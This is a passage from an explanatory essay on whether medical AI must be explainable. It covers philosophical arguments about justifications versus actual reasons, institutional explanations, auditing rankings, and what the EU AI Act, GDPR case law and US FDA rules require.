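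They conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can explain it. They don't want a justification for every prediction, but they think people have a strong claim to one when a decision distributes something scarce. Giving reasons exposes the decision-maker to criticism and shows respect for a patient who is refused care. But they warn that a justification may only placate people.

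They are sceptical of letting machines do this moral reasoning, whereas Muralidharan and colleagues, who also include Savulescu, would have a machine write the first draft. The two proposals are compatible if doctor and patient challenge the draft, as Alice did, but a busy clinic might print it out without discussing it.

### Is a good reason enough if it wasn't the real one?

Babic and colleagues compare a justification with a judge's written opinion. An appeal court examines whether the stated reasons are sound, and doesn't usually investigate what actually led the judge to the decision. Muralidharan and colleagues similarly argue that some people's bad reasons for opposing slavery don't weaken anyone else's good ones. A patient who has good reasons to accept a recommendation shouldn't reject it merely because the algorithm reached it badly.

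This is convincing when the stated reasons are enough on their own. If Hal loves food and would hate to spend his last months feeling sick, he has a good reason to refuse chemotherapy whatever the algorithm did. But then the algorithm has only prompted a conversation that Hal and his doctor should have had anyway.

The argument fails when the algorithm's output contains information that the stated reasons leave out. Suppose the algorithm recommended palliative care for Alice because a pattern in her blood tests meant that chemotherapy was unlikely to keep her alive for six months. The second system lacks this information and writes, from general medical knowledge, that chemotherapy would give her six months with moderate discomfort. Bob finds this plausible, Alice accepts the discomfort, and she dies after three months of treatment. Muralidharan and colleagues mention that the algorithm might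 have predicted that chemotherapy would not keep her alive until the birth, but she may not learn this from a justification that needn't be faithful.

Like the woman in Holm's breast cancer example, Alice needs to know the likely results of each treatment more than she needs to know how the algorithm works. Developers could build a system that reports its survival predictions separately from its recommendation, and hospitals could test those predictions without knowing how the system produced them.

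A justification that appeals to a procedure also depends on what really happened. Babic and colleagues consider whether a coin toss could justify Tom's place on the list. A fair lottery would put all 50 White patients first about once in 10²⁹ attempts, so Tom should not believe that a fair lottery produced the list. Even if the order looked less suspicious, "we drew lots" would justify it only if somebody had drawn lots. Likewise, a promise that race played no part would justify the order only if the promise were true.

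Babic and colleagues admit in a footnote that an appeal court would care if the judge had taken a bribe. A hidden penalty for Black patients seems to be a similar exception. Such a penalty would wrong Tom even if someone could find a respectable reason for ranking him 57th, and it would probably also lower the ranking of other patients for whom there was no such reason.

An auditor could test a justification by applying it to the other patients on the list. If Tom is 57th because his transplant is unlikely to succeed, patients with the same chance of success and the same need should be ranked near him. If 20 White patients with the same chance and need are all in the top 30, the hospital has given Tom a reason that it doesn't apply to others. The auditor would need the list and the patients' records, but not an explanation of how the algorithm calculated the ranking.

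### Who built the system and who checks it

In *Putting explainable AI in context*, Theunissen and Browning (2022) propose another kind of explanation, an institutional one, which describes what a system's makers intended it to do, which patients they trained and tested it on, how clinicians took part in the design, and when someone will check it again. They borrow the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's observation that a consent form reassures a patient before surgery only because she already trusts the training, certification and oversight of surgeons. Similarly, a heat map or an accuracy score means little to a doctor who has no reason to trust the people who produced it.

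One example is Google's system for detecting eye disease in people with diabetes. It was about 90% accurate on sharp, well-lit photographs, but often failed on the blurred or badly lit ones that nurses took in clinics. The clinics could have foreseen this if they had known what the training photographs looked like. A heat map for each patient would have helped them much less.

Theunissen and Browning also think an institutional explanation would have resolved the asthma case, because a list of the most important inputs would have shown asthma without mentioning the intensive treatment. But an institution can't warn doctors about an assumption it hasn't noticed, and in this case it took a readable model to reveal the assumption.

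Institutional explanations also go out of date. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals began using an Epic algorithm to predict which patients would deteriorate, although nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning think this may have been reasonable when doctors knew so little. Eight months later, the virus, the patients and the treatments had changed, so the original reasons for relying on the algorithm no longer held.

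They describe a friend who had just finished a gruelling course of chemotherapy. Her doctors said that a system predicted a much lower risk of recurrence if she had another round. They couldn't tell her how it had been trained, which cancers it was most reliable for or when it had last been evaluated, but the doctors still pressed her to agree. This is a single anecdote, but it illustrates how the different questions fit together. She needed the missing facts about the system to judge whether to believe the prediction. She also needed to know the size of the benefit, because a fall from 40% to 20% and a fall from 4% to 2% both halve the risk. She needed both to decide whether the benefit was worth more chemotherapy.

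### Does political legitimacy require explainable AI?

The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure bases the demand for explanations on public reason, John Rawls's idea that those who exercise power over citizens must justify it with reasons citizens could accept. Because medical decisions affect people's vital interests, Maclure thinks organisations should be legally required to be able to explain their algorithmic decisions. People's minds are opaque too, but courts, appeals and official reviews make people state their reasons and let others examine them. Maclure thinks there is no equivalent way to obtain and examine the reasons behind an unexplainable AI's decisions.

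One reply is that medicine already has the institutions Maclure wants. Blackman and Veerapen quote a critic of explainability requirements who says that health justice "never necessitated full transparency in how medical tools work", only good reasons for decisions and opportunities to challenge them. Clinical trials, regulators, funding bodies and professional guidelines can supply reasons for using a black box, much as they do for lithium. If Maclure holds that legitimacy requires knowing how a tool works, many accepted drugs fail the test too. A well-tested black box can meet the weaker requirement that there be good reasons for using it.

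The dilemma is a strong objection to banning black boxes from diagnosis. But it depends on the institutions doing their job, and the shortage of trials puts that in doubt.

A good reason for using a system does not justify each decision made with it. Tom may accept that the regulator was right to approve the kidney algorithm and still ask why he is ranked 57th. Norman Daniels and James Sabin's widely used standard for rationing healthcare requires public, relevant reasons and a chance to appeal. Tom will find it hard to appeal if nobody can tell him which facts about him would have put him higher.

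### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes its strictest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. These include medical AI that an outside body must assess under the rules for medical devices. Two articles concern what the people using such a system must be able to understand:

- Article 13 requires companies to make these systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must cover matters such as accuracy and known risks and, "where applicable", any features that help explain the output.
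- Article 14 requires human oversight. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly and override it.

Neither article applies yet. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed both. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices.

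Some devices may be exempt from these duties for longer. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) reports that a system already on the market by the relevant date need not comply unless someone significantly modifies it, although systems intended for public authorities must comply from the end of 2030. Under the provisional deal of May 2026, the EU also plans to limit the Act's requirements where medical device rules already impose similar ones, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026).

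Scholars disagree about whether European law requires explainable models. Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt (2024), in *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, read the AI Act as requiring clinical AI either to be interpretable or to come with post hoc explanations. Such a rule would be controversial, since 27 of the 44 papers they reviewed argued against a general requirement and 17 argued for one. Blackman and Veerapen discuss a broader argument, that the right to free and informed consent in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires explainable AI. They conclude that European fundamental rights rule out only black boxes that make clinical decisions autonomously. They leave open whether a general account of a system's inputs, training data and performance would give patients enough information.

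The weaker reading seems to fit Articles 13 and 14 better. The words "where applicable" suggest that some lawful systems will have no features that explain their output. A dermatologist can also interpret a score of 0.81 without knowing how the classifier calculated it, if she knows what share of lesions with that score are malignant and which patients the figure applies to. Because the articles don't yet apply, the courts have not had to choose between the readings.

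Article 14 is closest to Ferrario and Loi's view because it relies on a person to check the AI rather than trust it. Whether this works depends on that person's ability to recognise the AI's errors, and the experiments with explanations give little reason to be confident in that ability.

Article 86 of the Act gives a person affected by a decision a separate right to ask the organisation using a high-risk system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person thinks it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

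This covers only systems listed in Annex III. The list includes AI for emergency patient triage and for deciding who is eligible for public healthcare, so it might cover Tom's kidney queue if a public body ran it. It doesn't include a skin classifier that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

It is unclear whether anyone can use the right yet. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* says the amendment leaves dates it doesn't address unchanged. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed until December 2027, and without them the right may not cover any systems.

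People who use their right to an explanation will be entitled to know what part the AI played and what the decision was based on. This is closer to a justification than to an account of the model's calculations. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the information must be good enough for people to challenge the decision effectively.

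Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. These are mainly the decisions covered by Article 22, which a computer makes alone and which have legal or similarly serious effects. Lawyers long disputed whether Article 15 included a right to an explanation of an individual decision, because the regulation explicitly mentions such a right only in Recital 71, part of its non-binding preamble.

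The EU's Court of Justice settled much of this dispute in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Saying how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complicated formula would not. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a court or regulator, which then weighs the competing interests.

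The words "actually applied" mean that a company could not meet the duty by inventing a respectable reason afterwards. The ruling is therefore closer to demanding motivating reasons than to accepting any good reason. However, a statement about what would have changed the result can be exactly true of a black box, as in the example of the patient whose predicted risk would have been 30% without a fever.

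If a European hospital let an AI discharge patients without a doctor, as DERM does in England, those patients might have a right to such an explanation. A patient whose dermatologist examines the lesion and decides for herself probably would not, at least under these provisions. The patient's right is less clear if the dermatologist approves every label without examining the lesion, since the AI would in effect be deciding alone.

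### What American law requires

US law doesn't generally give patients a right to explanations, but it may spare a company from regulation if its software lets doctors check the advice. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must advise a health professional and must not analyse medical images. The professional must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

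The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support explains how companies can meet this last condition. It recommends a plain-language account of the software's purpose, inputs and logic, and of the data and studies behind it. Much of this is what Theunissen and Browning would call an institutional explanation. Clinicians also need time to use the explanation, and a nurse responding to a sepsis alert may not have enough.

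Software that fails the test is still legal, but the company has to follow the FDA's rules for medical devices. The FDA has authorised many black boxes. The dermatologist's classifier analyses images, so it is a device however explainable it is.

American law thus reflects two of the rival views of trust. The exemption is based on the idea that professionals who can examine the reasons for advice need less regulatory protection. The rules for devices are closer to the view that tested reliability is enough.

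Language models make the exemption harder to apply, because a doctor can look up the guidelines that a model cites but can't tell whether the model used them to reach its answer. A black box that cites good guidelines could meet the condition if "the basis" of a recommendation means evidence that the doctor can verify, but not if it means whatever led the model to its answer.
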